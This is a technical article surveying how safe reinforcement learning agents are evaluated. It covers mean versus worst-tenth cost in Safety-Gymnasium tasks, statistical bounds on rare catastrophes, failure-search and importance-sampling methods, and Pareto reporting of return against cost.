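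| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst-tenth cost | Worst tenth / budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
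| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

No combination of algorithm and task stays within budget in its costliest tenth of episodes. Only CPO on PointGoal1 has a mean cost within budget, but its cost in the worst tenth of episodes is higher than that of three algorithms whose mean costs exceed the budget. That tenth accounts for 73% of CPO's total cost on the task, compared with 23% for TRPO-Lagrangian.

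Eight of the nine combinations in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* were over budget on average, so reporting mean cost would have caught them. The ninth, CPO, was safe on average but not in its worst episodes. However, it barely did the task, with a return of 2.9 against about 25 for the best agents. Later tests on a task where the robot has to push a box produced two more such cases. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a worst-tenth cost of 76, and OQ-SAC, an algorithm built for the study, had 20 and 204. Both had returns of about zero.

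Tetteh and Fleming report a tail-to-mean cost ratio of 10.2 for that OQ-SAC result. The ratio can't exceed 10, because the costliest tenth of episodes can't contain more than all the cost, so the excess must come from rounding the mean. Nearly all the cost came from that tenth of episodes.

### Stricter constraints on the same tasks

The obvious remedy is a stricter constraint or one that targets the highest-cost episodes. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of such constraints. In the list below, a critic is a neural network that predicts future reward or cost from a given state and action.

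- **Feasibility gating:** a critic predicts whether the agent is heading for a violation, and the agent puts safety ahead of return where it is.
- **Budget as state:** the agent sees its remaining budget, as in Sauté RL.
- **Tail-driven Lagrangian:** the weight on cost depends on the worst-tenth cost of the last ten training episodes, which is the cost of a single episode, or on their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
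- **Quantile critic:** a critic predicts the whole distribution of future cost from each state, and the agent incurs a penalty for the costly end of it.

All four kinds failed in the same way on PointGoal1. As the penalties on cost grew, the return fell towards zero, but the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. The two kinds that also ran on PointButton1 had worst-tenth costs between 200 and 420, with returns near zero. The general pattern is better supported than any single figure, because each of the 38 training runs used a different configuration and only one seed. Only 16 of the runs, all on PointGoal1, have the full test results.

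Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so a penalty on hazards also discourages the task. This would explain the lost return but not the high costs, since a robot that has stopped pursuing its goal should be able to avoid hazards. The robot may sometimes get stuck inside a hazard. In the costliest navigation episodes of a separate test, the cost kept rising through much of the episode, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it.

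### Why did the running robots do better?

The results were much better on four tasks where a robot has to run without breaking a speed limit. The figures below are averages over three seeds, or five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d.

| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC worst tenth | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
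| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed for three of the tasks. For Walker2d, it was tail-safe on four of five seeds, and the fifth had a worst-tenth cost of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian, which constrains only the mean, was tail-safe on every seed for Ant and Walker2d.

Training on the tail was not necessary for tail safety on these tasks. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised mean cost was also tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and its return on Hopper was higher (1,246). Tetteh and Fleming also made SAC-Lagrangian tail-safe on both tasks by lowering its mean-cost budget to 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper, though they tried this with only one seed. Its return on HalfCheetah was then 1,693, well below OQ-SAC's.

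Their explanation is that an algorithm can limit the cost of the worst episodes when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. In a test of 200 episodes, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every episode on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% on Walker2d, and its returns were high. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had returns close to zero. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high return, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

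This is partly true by definition, since a tail-safe policy must be within budget in more than 90% of its episodes. But the safe episodes of the running robots also had high returns, which the definition doesn't guarantee. A single-seed experiment with different numbers of hazards on PointGoal1 illustrates that frequent safe episodes aren't enough by themselves.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Worst-tenth cost |
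|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

With two hazards, only six episodes were over budget, but their costs must have averaged at least 177 to produce that tail. With one hazard, the robot did the task well and ten episodes went over budget, by an average of 16. None of the settings was tail-safe, so the experiment doesn't show at what point control becomes possible.

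Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of cost structure from that of task type, because at least one method controlled the tail on every running task but none did on any navigation task. Most results also rest on three seeds, and each worst-tenth cost is based on ten episodes per run.

An earlier experiment suggests that navigation itself may not be why the worst episodes go so far over budget. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ORAC, which OQ-SAC adapts, and tested it on a modified PointGoal1. Episodes lasted 400 steps with a budget of 10, equivalent to a budget of 25 for 1,000 steps. ORAC had a return of 32.8, compared with 35.1 for SAC-Lagrangian, and its costliest quarter of episodes averaged a cost of 10.0. The costliest tenth can average at most 2.5 times as much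 as the costliest quarter, so for ORAC it averaged at most 2.5 times the budget. In the 2026 study, the lowest worst-tenth average for a standard algorithm on PointGoal1 was 4.4 times the budget. ORAC trained for five million steps rather than one million, and the simulator moved further in each step, so either difference could explain the better result.

### Constraining the tail and reporting it

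An algorithm can limit the tail in training while the paper reports only the mean, and the reverse is also possible.

| Algorithm | Quantity limited in training | Test costs reported |
|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | Critic's estimate of tail cost | Mean and CVaR |
| ORAC | Critic's estimate of tail cost | Mean and CVaR |
| SL-SAC | Tail cost, from a critic and from recent episodes | Mean only |
| The five standard algorithms above | Mean cost | Mean and CVaR |

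SL-SAC, the algorithm of Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, had the lowest mean cost on seven of ten tasks. This is weak evidence about its worst episodes, because the worst tenth of episodes can average ten times the budget while the mean over all episodes stays within it.

In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) trained on the tail of the cost distribution and also measured it. Their simplest test environment had one hazard and one goal, both in fixed places, and a cost budget of 15. They trained WCSAC at risk levels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

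| Agent | Return | Mean cost | Worst-half cost | Worst-tenth cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.97 | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
| CPO | 0.84 | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, level 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, level 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, level 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost is within budget, while SAC, which ignores cost, exceeds it. But in the worst tenth of episodes, SAC-Lagrangian's cost is about two and a half times as high as SAC's. SAC-Lagrangian had also learned to reach the goal, unlike CPO in the 2026 study, so it is a better example of a working policy with an acceptable mean cost but dangerous worst episodes.

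The result could still come from one bad training run. Yang and colleagues (2021) pooled 300 episodes from three runs and averaged the 30 costliest, whereas Tetteh and Fleming calculate the tail cost for each run and then average across runs. If one of three runs produces a policy that costs 60 in every episode and the other two produce policies that cost nothing, the pooled worst-tenth cost is 60, but the average of the three runs' worst-tenth costs is 20, which is within a budget of 25.

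WCSAC trained at level 0.1 was the only agent with a worst-tenth cost within budget, and its return was negative. Nearly all its cost still came from the costliest tenth of episodes, as with SAC-Lagrangian. Training on the tail reduced the total cost but did not spread it more evenly across episodes. A lower budget for the mean might have done the same. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya also found that lower levels reduced SL-SAC's average cost during training. For the same budget, a limit on the tail is at least as strict as a limit on the mean, so a fair test of tail training would compare agents with similar mean costs.

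ORAC's first test shows more directly how the two constraints can lead to different behaviour. In a small maze with a cost budget of 5, the short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is there, and the long path always costs 4. If the guard appears 10% of the time, the short path costs 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 on average. It therefore has a lower average cost than the long path, and it is also faster. But in the worst 5% of episodes it costs 20, so a limit on the tail at level 0.05 rules it out.

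SAC-Lagrangian always learned the short path. WCSAC learned the long path in only 30% of ten runs and otherwise got stuck without taking either path. ORAC, which favours actions that might have a high reward and a low tail cost, learned the long path in 80% of runs. An agent that gets stuck and never enters a guarded or costly square also has the lowest possible tail cost.

### Why a critic's tail is not the tail of whole episodes

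WCSAC and ORAC constrain a critic's prediction of future cost, which differs in several ways from the whole-episode cost reported in their result tables.

First, the critic estimates the discounted cost of an episode rather than its total cost. In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) convert the budget to a discounted one by assuming that costs are spread evenly over an episode, which they acknowledge is not strictly correct. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a budget of 25 becomes 2.5. Measured from the first step, 150 unsafe steps have a discounted cost of 78 if they come at the start, 15 if they are spread evenly and 0.02 if they come at the end. The algorithm also uses predictions from later states, so it doesn't miss late violations altogether.

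WCSAC adjusts its weight on cost using the predicted tail cost averaged over many past states. Ignoring discounting, suppose 90% of layouts are easy and cost 0, 10% are hard and cost 150, and the agent can see from the start which kind it faces. The predicted tail cost is then 0 at the start of an easy layout and 150 at the start of a hard one. The average over starting states is 15, so the weight falls if the budget is above 15, even though the worst 10% of episodes cost 150 each. The WCSAC papers formally define safety more strictly, requiring the predicted tail cost to be within budget in every state the agent visits.

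Third, the critic may be built on the wrong cost distribution. The original WCSAC models future cost as a normal distribution, which puts the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes at 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Policy B has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 45, so the formula gives 94, while the true value is 150. For the worst half of episodes, the formula overestimates the average cost, giving 51 instead of 30.

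Yang and colleagues (2022) compared the bell curve with a critic that learns the shape from data, using ten seeds and a budget of 25. These are the results at level 0.5.

| Task | Critic | Return | Mean cost | Worst-half cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | Bell curve | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 |
| PointGoal | Learned shape | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 |
| CarButton | Bell curve | 7.1 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| CarButton | Learned shape | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

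With the bell curve, the weight on cost soon settled at a low value, apparently because the algorithm treated an unsafe policy as safe. The curve's shape cannot be the only reason for the failure. The formula uses only the mean at level 1.0, and that version also failed, with mean costs of 40.4 and 65.0.

SL-SAC avoids part of the problem by setting its weight from the actual costs of recent episodes, though its policy still learns from a critic. Tetteh and Fleming tried this kind of weight on navigation tasks without success. The tail of the distribution of whole-episode costs has to be measured in a separate test, whatever an algorithm constrains in training.

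### Which level, and which budget?

Whether a policy passes can depend on the CVaR level. With a budget of 25, policy B fails at level 0.1, where its CVaR is 150, and at 0.5, where it is 30, but passes at 0.9, where it is 16.7. Above a level of 0.75, B even looks safer than A because its CVaR is lower.

ORAC's results show the same thing with trained agents. These are for a budget of 10.

| Task | Agent | Worst-half cost | Worst-quarter cost |
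|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | WCSAC, trained at 0.5 | 8.7 | 11.9 |
| PointGoal1 | ORAC, trained at 0.5 | 8.9 | 12.4 |
| PointButton1 | ORAC, trained at 0.5 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| PointButton1 | WCSAC, trained at 0.25 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| PointButton1 | ORAC, trained at 0.25 | 8.7 | 12.7 |

All five pass at level 0.5 and fail at 0.25, including the two that trained at 0.25. The term "risk-averse" therefore means little without a level, and a level of 0.5 still takes the average over the worst half of all episodes.

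Some researchers choose the risk level by performance. Eckel and colleagues ran WCSAC at 0.5 because that level had performed best overall in the original work. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) compares its method with WCSAC at 0.9, a level that it describes as almost risk-neutral and that was also chosen for performance. This is reasonable for choosing a strong baseline, but the level used in a safety test should depend on how often the user can accept a bad episode.

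CVaR is harder to estimate at low levels. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya prove that the error in a critic's CVaR is at most its typical error across the whole distribution divided by the square root of the level. If the typical error is 5, the bound is about 7 at level 0.5, 16 at 0.1 and 50 at 0.01. Test estimates also rely on fewer episodes at lower levels. Out of 100 episodes, 50 are used at level 0.5, ten at 0.1 and one at 0.01.

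Episode length also determines what counts as the tail. McCarthy and colleagues tested ORAC on heating and cooling a building through occasional power cuts, using month-long episodes. With SAC-Lagrangian, the worst 5% of months had a cost only 11% above the average month's, because each month contains many ordinary hours. ORAC had a slightly higher tail cost than WCSAC but broke the temperature limit less often during power cuts, when a resident would most need protection. Detecting long violations within an episode requires a different measure, such as EMCC.

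The tail should also not necessarily have the same budget as the mean. A mean budget of 25 allows some episodes to exceed 25 as long as others stay below it, and applying the same limit to the worst tenth removes most of that allowance. If cost stands for wear on a motor, only the total over many episodes may matter, in which case a tail limit of 25 would sacrifice return without any benefit. If an episode with 100 unsafe steps could injure someone, a mean limit of 25 is much too loose.

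Tetteh and Fleming use 25 for both, but their main navigation result hardly depends on it, since all nine combinations of standard algorithm and task would also have failed with a tail budget of 100. The choice matters more in close cases. The one unsafe Walker2d seed, at 28.3, would pass with a tail budget of 30, and the robot with one hazard, at 40.9, would pass with 50.

A designer who limits only the mean cost has to set the budget at 2.5 to guarantee that the worst tenth of episodes average no more than 25. Even then, one episode in 100 could cost 250 if the other 99 cost nothing, because CVaR averages over the worst tenth and hides differences within it. A failure that happens once in 10,000 episodes would probably not appear in the test.

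## Can a test score reveal a rare catastrophe?

A test score can fail to reveal a catastrophe either because the catastrophe happens during the test but adds almost nothing to the cost, or because it is so rare that it never happens during the test.

### When a fatal crash costs 1

If each unsafe step adds 1 to an episode's cost, a robot that grazes a hazard for 30 steps exceeds the usual budget of 25, but a robot that hits a person at full speed, ending the episode, has a cost of only 1. Even if this happened in every episode, the robot's worst-tenth cost (the average of the costliest 10% of episodes) would be 1.

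Graded costs help only if they cover the right events. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues use graded costs for hazard regions and for rising above a height limit, but they score collisions with solid obstacles as 0 or 1, so a gentle bump gets the same cost as a crash. A cost based on impact force would distinguish the two, but only if someone can say how much worse one force is than another.

A designer can also add a large one-off cost for a crash. Any cost above 30 makes the crash worse than the long graze, but keeping crashes rare under a mean budget takes a far larger one. If a crash costs K and nothing else costs anything, a mean budget of 25 allows crashes in a fraction 25/K of episodes. With K at 1,000, that is one episode in 40. Limiting crashes to one episode in 10,000 takes a K of 250,000, which makes the mean cost almost useless as a test result. At that crash rate, 100 test episodes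 would usually include no crashes, and a single crash would add 2,500 to the mean.

A designer who counts catastrophes separately doesn't have to say how many grazes equal a death, but still has to decide what counts as a catastrophe and how often one is acceptable. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) formulate this as a constrained problem, with a cost of 1 in a catastrophic final state. The expected cost is then the probability of catastrophe, and the budget is the highest acceptable probability. They point out that constrained reinforcement learning methods are not designed for violations this rare.

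*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader failure count, in which an episode fails if its cost exceeds the budget or the agent does not complete the task. An episode that ends early counts as incomplete, so a crash that ends an episode is a failure even if the accumulated cost is low. But a robot that stands still also fails, so the combined rate does not measure how much harm was done.

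### What a clean test rules out

Let p be the probability that an episode contains a catastrophe. If episodes are independent, the probability of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)^n. A clean test makes a high p implausible, and the usual cut-off is the p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper limit, and for large n it is close to 3/n.

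| Clean episodes | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95%, or 1 in 34 |
| 128 | 2.31%, or 1 in 43 |
| 1,000 | 0.30%, or 1 in 334 |
| 10,000 | 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or about 1 in 10,000 |

The second row is the size of the test that Tomilin and colleagues run on each trained policy. Even if no robot crashed in 128 episodes, the crash rate could still be 2%. Pooling the ten seeds gives 1,280 episodes, but these come from ten different networks, so a pooled result with no crashes wouldn't show that any particular network's crash rate is below 1 in 400.

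The limit also applies to rare successes. *REIN* (2026), a paper on the reliability of language models, uses it to show that even if a model fails a question 64 times in a row, it might still answer it correctly up to 4.57% of the time.

A simulator can often supply the missing episodes. Thirty thousand episodes of 1,000 steps are 30 million steps, or 6% of the 500 million that a CRAX agent takes in training. A physical robot that needs a minute per episode would have to run for about three weeks without a failure. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes about 3 million clean episodes, which would take the robot nearly six years and require six times as many simulator steps as the training run.

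*ProbTest* (2025) turns the same reasoning into a software test. The tester chooses a failure probability, and if the true probability is higher, the test should find a violation at least 95% of the time. In trials on reinforcement learning agents whose failure rates were above the chosen level, it found a violation at least 99% of the time.

GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each policy and test condition in Safety-Gymnasium. They used the Clopper–Pearson bound, which gives the same kind of limit but also allows for failures. A four-legged robot trained with TRPO-Lagrangian never went over budget, and their upper limit on its rate of over-budget episodes was 0.04%. The table gives 0.03% for a clean test of that size, but their limit is looser because it has to hold for nine noise settings at once.

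GS and colleagues trained that robot with a budget of 25 but tested it with a budget of 100, so an episode with 100 unsafe steps still counted as safe. The bound also applies only to one network from one training run, so another run of the same algorithm would need its own test.

Requiring the upper limit, not just the observed rate, to meet the threshold can change whether a policy is accepted. GS and colleagues accept a policy if the upper limit on its combined failure rate is at most 5%. They rejected a policy trained with TRPO-Lagrangian for a car-like robot because its upper limit was 5.10%, even though it failed in 4.60% of episodes.

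### Why worst-tenth cost doesn't help

Suppose a policy has a cost of 10 in an ordinary episode and 1,000 in a catastrophic one, and an average of one episode in 10,000 is catastrophic. About 99% of 100-episode tests contain no catastrophe, so their worst-tenth cost, the average over the worst 10 episodes, is 10. Nearly all the other tests contain exactly one catastrophe, which raises that average to (9 × 10 + 1,000)/10 = 109.

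More episodes would not fix this, because the policy's true worst-tenth cost is only 10.99. Catastrophes make up just a thousandth of the worst tenth of episodes. Isolating them would require a level of 0.0001 instead of 0.1, and 100 test episodes are too few to estimate the cost at that level. A critic that predicts the tail during training has the same problem unless the training data include the catastrophe.

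### When the conditions change

The upper limit applies to episodes drawn the same way as those in the test. GS and colleagues start each test episode from a fresh random state and draw its noise separately, so the episodes are independent. In use, one faulty sensor can spoil a whole day of episodes, so a thousand clean episodes from a single day in one building are weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

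They also measured how quickly a result stops applying when conditions change. In the Goal task with the Point robot, a TRPO-Lagrangian policy had a combined failure rate of 2.9%, with an upper limit of 3.3%. Random action noise at the 10% setting hardly changed this, but also adding observation noise at the same setting raised the failure rate to 68%.

Much of an increase like this can come from robots that no longer finish the task. For the car-like robot, GS and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately:

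| Policy for the car-like robot | Observation noise | Over budget | Task not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| PPO | 5% setting | 14.6% | 70.1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | none | 3.7% | 10.1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5% setting | 18.5% | 83.1% |

Noise made the PPO robot useless but slightly safer. With noise, the PPO-Lagrangian robot went over budget five times as often as without it, and more often than the PPO robot, which was trained without regard to cost. Someone relying on a tight bound from the noise-free test would have had no warning of this.

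### Searching for failures

When failures are rare, a tester can search for them instead of choosing episodes at random. If an agent fails with probability p per episode, random testing needs about 1/p episodes on average to find one failure. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor of failure on data from earlier, weaker versions of an agent, which failed more often. They then tested the final agent in the situations with the highest predicted risk of failure. For a simulated car and a simulated humanoid, this search found failures multiple orders of magnitude faster than random testing. Random testing could miss failures entirely, sometimes even when it used as much computation as the agent's training.

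The method assumes that strong agents fail in ways related to how weak ones fail. This is reasonable if the agent has only become better at avoiding the same mistakes, but less so if it has learned to drive at speeds that its earlier versions never reached.

Failures that need two rare conditions at once are especially hard to find by chance. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* that if a dangerous situation comes up once in 1,000 episodes and the system fails in one in 1,000 of those, random testing needs about a million episodes per failure. Their method trains a generative model to produce situations and the system's behaviour together, and steers it towards combinations that are close to failure according to a learned score. It needs real simulations only to train the score and check the candidates.

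Other searches have found failures in learned robot controllers that standard tests did not show. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) makes small changes to the shape of an object until a robot can no longer grasp, insert or open it. Shapes found in simulation also caused grasping and insertion failures on real robots. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses a proxy that is easier to test, such as a simulator, to choose tests for the real target. It found manipulation tasks where the proxy succeeded and the target failed, which testing the proxy alone would not have revealed.

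Engineers can study the failures these searches find and fix their causes, but the searches do not show how often the failures will happen in use. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) reports a search that covered 84% of the safety-critical scenarios for Baidu's Apollo driving system, far more than random testing did. This figure measures how much the search covered, not how often Apollo will fail. The scenarios also came from a database of past crashes in China, so the 84% excludes any new kind of crash that only an automated car would cause.

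A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. The agent may be safe, or the search may have missed the conditions in which it fails. The zero-failure limit doesn't apply, because the episodes were not a random sample of normal use.

### From failures to a failure rate

Importance sampling can estimate the failure rate from a biased search. The tester makes dangerous conditions more common than they really are, then weights each failure by its true probability divided by its probability in the test.

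Suppose a road is icy in 0.1% of episodes, and a car crashes in 10% of icy episodes and never on a dry road. The true crash rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary episodes would probably contain no crash. If the tester makes half of the 1,000 episodes icy, about 50 end in a crash. Each crash is given a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, which equals the true rate.

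Now suppose the car also crashes in one dry episode in 10,000, which doubles the true crash rate. The test has only 500 dry episodes, so 95% of the time it contains no dry crash, and the estimate is half the true rate. If a dry crash does occur, its weight is about 2, and the estimate rises to ten times the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

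*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) tests several estimators on a pendulum that can fall to the left or right. An older method learned to push the pendulum in only one direction and underestimated the failure rate by 54%. The paper's own method chooses each disturbance according to the current state, and it found both kinds of fall.

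They tested it on four simulated systems with failure rates between 2 and 7 in 100,000, including a pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian and an aircraft avoiding the ground. With 50,000 simulations, random testing would produce only one to three failures, and its typical error was between 28% and 81%, compared with 6% to 18% for the new method. However, the pendulum and the car had rule-based controllers, and a neural network may fail in more varied ways.

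Uesato and colleagues estimated failure rates as well, and this too was orders of magnitude faster than random testing.

A related approach estimates the rate of rare failures by making the system itself fail more often. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a language model with extra training to write secure code. In their main example, a sample of 2,000 outputs usually contained no insecure code, which was not enough to determine the failure rate. They reversed the effect of the extra training on the model's word choices and continued in that direction until failures were common. They then extrapolated from 1,024 outputs of the weakened model to the original model's failure rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, for rates down to a few in 100,000.

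On one task, the weakened model produced none of the kinds of failure found in the direct count. The importance sampling estimate was then about 1% of the true rate, while the extrapolated estimate was 31% too high. On another task, the extrapolated estimate was 12% of the true rate. Like the 2018 search, the method relies on a weaker system to show how a stronger one fails.

Few of these estimates come with a guarantee. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit on the failure rate estimated by importance sampling, which holds for a finite number of simulations. They include some ordinary episodes in the sample so that no failure can have an extreme weight. For a simulated quadrotor with a failure rate of about 1.37%, a million simulations gave a limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for random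 testing.

For much rarer failures, the guarantee can require more simulations than a plain random test. Even if no failure occurs in n simulations, the guarantee's formula gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of at least 8.6/n, compared with about 3/n for a plain random test. Bounding the rate at 1 in 10,000 would therefore take at least 86,000 simulations instead of about 30,000.

All these rates also depend on an assumed model of the world. Delecki and colleagues need a probability for every disturbance, which designers usually take from real data or expert judgement. If a crash requires a gust of wind that is ten times too rare in the model, the estimated crash rate will be ten times too low, however many simulations the tester runs.

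## How is the trade-off between return and cost reported?

A cost budget makes cost a pass-or-fail test, and the algorithms that pass can be ranked by return. The alternative is to report return and cost separately and look for the algorithms that no other algorithm beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on both return and cost, and better on one of them. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. These are the three example policies again:

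| Policy | Return | Mean cost | Worst-tenth cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 14 | 15 | 150 |
| C | 16 | 26 | 26 |

By mean cost, B dominates A because it has a higher return and a lower cost. Neither B nor C dominates the other, so the front consists of B and C. By worst-tenth cost, C dominates B, and the front consists of A and C. C is on both fronts even though its mean cost is over the usual budget of 25.

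Fronts can also show things in published results that a pass mark hides. Tomilin and colleagues report these averages for the easiest level of Point Circle, CRAX's version of the circle-driving task:

| Algorithm | Return | Cost | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 127.0 | 45.0 | Yes |
| Sauté RL | 120.2 | 46.0 | No |
| CRPO | 114.5 | 24.7 | Yes |
| PPOCost | 103.8 | 11.9 | Yes |
| P3O | 96.7 | 29.0 | No |
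| PID-Lagrangian | 90.5 | 21.8 | No |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 89.9 | 25.3 | No |
| FOCOPS | 88.7 | 32.5 | No |

With a cost budget of 25, CRPO ranks first and PPOCost second. The Pareto front also shows that PPOCost, which has no budget and subtracts cost from reward, dominates four methods designed to respect a budget. Those four were allowed about twice the cost that PPOCost incurred, but achieved lower returns.

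### One point or a curve?

Each algorithm in that table contributes a single point, which depends on how the researchers configured the algorithm. PPOCost used a penalty weight of 1. The same weight gave a cost of 150.8 on Point Push, where the robot pushes a block, so PPOCost's good result on Point Circle was partly luck.

Suppose one algorithm has a return of 14 at a cost of 15, and another has a return of 16 at a cost of 26, so neither dominates. The first algorithm is then retrained with a looser budget, which raises its cost to 26. If it now earns 18, it is better than the second at that cost. If it earns only 15, the second is the better choice for anyone who can accept a cost of 26. The two original points don't show which of these would happen, so researchers have to retrain each algorithm at several budgets or penalty weights and plot the resulting curve.

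Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with only three cost budgets: 15, 25 and 35. It adapted to each budget on all the tasks. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it.

Theory predicts an asymmetry in this direction. Suppose a fair coin toss before each episode decides whether to use the best policy for a budget of 15 or the best policy for a budget of 35. The expected cost is then at most 25, and the expected return is halfway between the returns of the two policies. The best policy for a budget of 25 must earn at least that much, so lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduces the return by at least as much as raising it to 35 would increase it. This holds only for the best possible policies, and trained policies could deviate from it. Three budgets are also too few to show where the return starts to fall steeply.

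### How sensitive are return and cost to the penalty weight?

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed trade-off curves in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 25 fixed weights on cost, from 0.1 to 10. They used ten seeds for each weight on each task, for a total of 2,000 training runs. They plotted return and cost against the weight, which papers call the Lagrange multiplier, and return against cost.

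The slope of return against cost tells a designer how much return one more unit of permitted cost would buy. It varied both between tasks and within them:

- On PointCircle1, return fell steeply as cost dropped below about 20, but costs above 20 brought little extra return.
- On PointButton1, the slope was roughly constant.
- On the hopping task with a speed limit, the curve was steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again beyond that.

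The weight that produced a given cost also differed between tasks, although Spoor and colleagues had rescaled the cost term so that a weight of 1 balanced reward and cost in every task. Even within one task, the curve poorly predicted the cost of new training runs. When they trained ten seeds with the weight at which the curve indicated average cost should be 25, the cost was 4.75 on PointCircle1 and between 0.5 and 6.3 on the four running and hopping tasks. They attribute such errors to smoothing the curves.

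A more fundamental reason may be that no fixed weight reliably produces certain intermediate costs, such as 25 in the earlier example. There, the agent switches between the cautious policy (cost 0) and the bold one (cost 50) at a weight of 0.22.

This is consistent with the theory. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a standard result that every point on the front is optimal for some weight if the set of achievable outcomes is convex. The set is convex when agents can mix policies at random. At a weight of 0.22, the coin toss between the two policies is optimal, but so is each policy on its own, and training can end at any of the three.

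In one experiment on the HalfCheetah running task, Spoor and colleagues chose a fixed weight to give a cost of 400. The average cost was 284, with a standard deviation of 428. An episode there can cost at most 1,000, so this standard deviation is close to the largest possible for that average, and most runs must have ended with a robot that was speeding either nearly all the time or hardly ever. An averaged curve can therefore show a compromise between return and cost that almost none of the trained policies offers. With two methods that adjust the weight automatically, the standard deviations were 191 and 62.

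Small penalty weights can also reduce return. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 on each task to find the largest that kept more than 75% of the return earned without a penalty. On a task where a car drives to a goal, even a weight of 0.3 kept only 75% or less.

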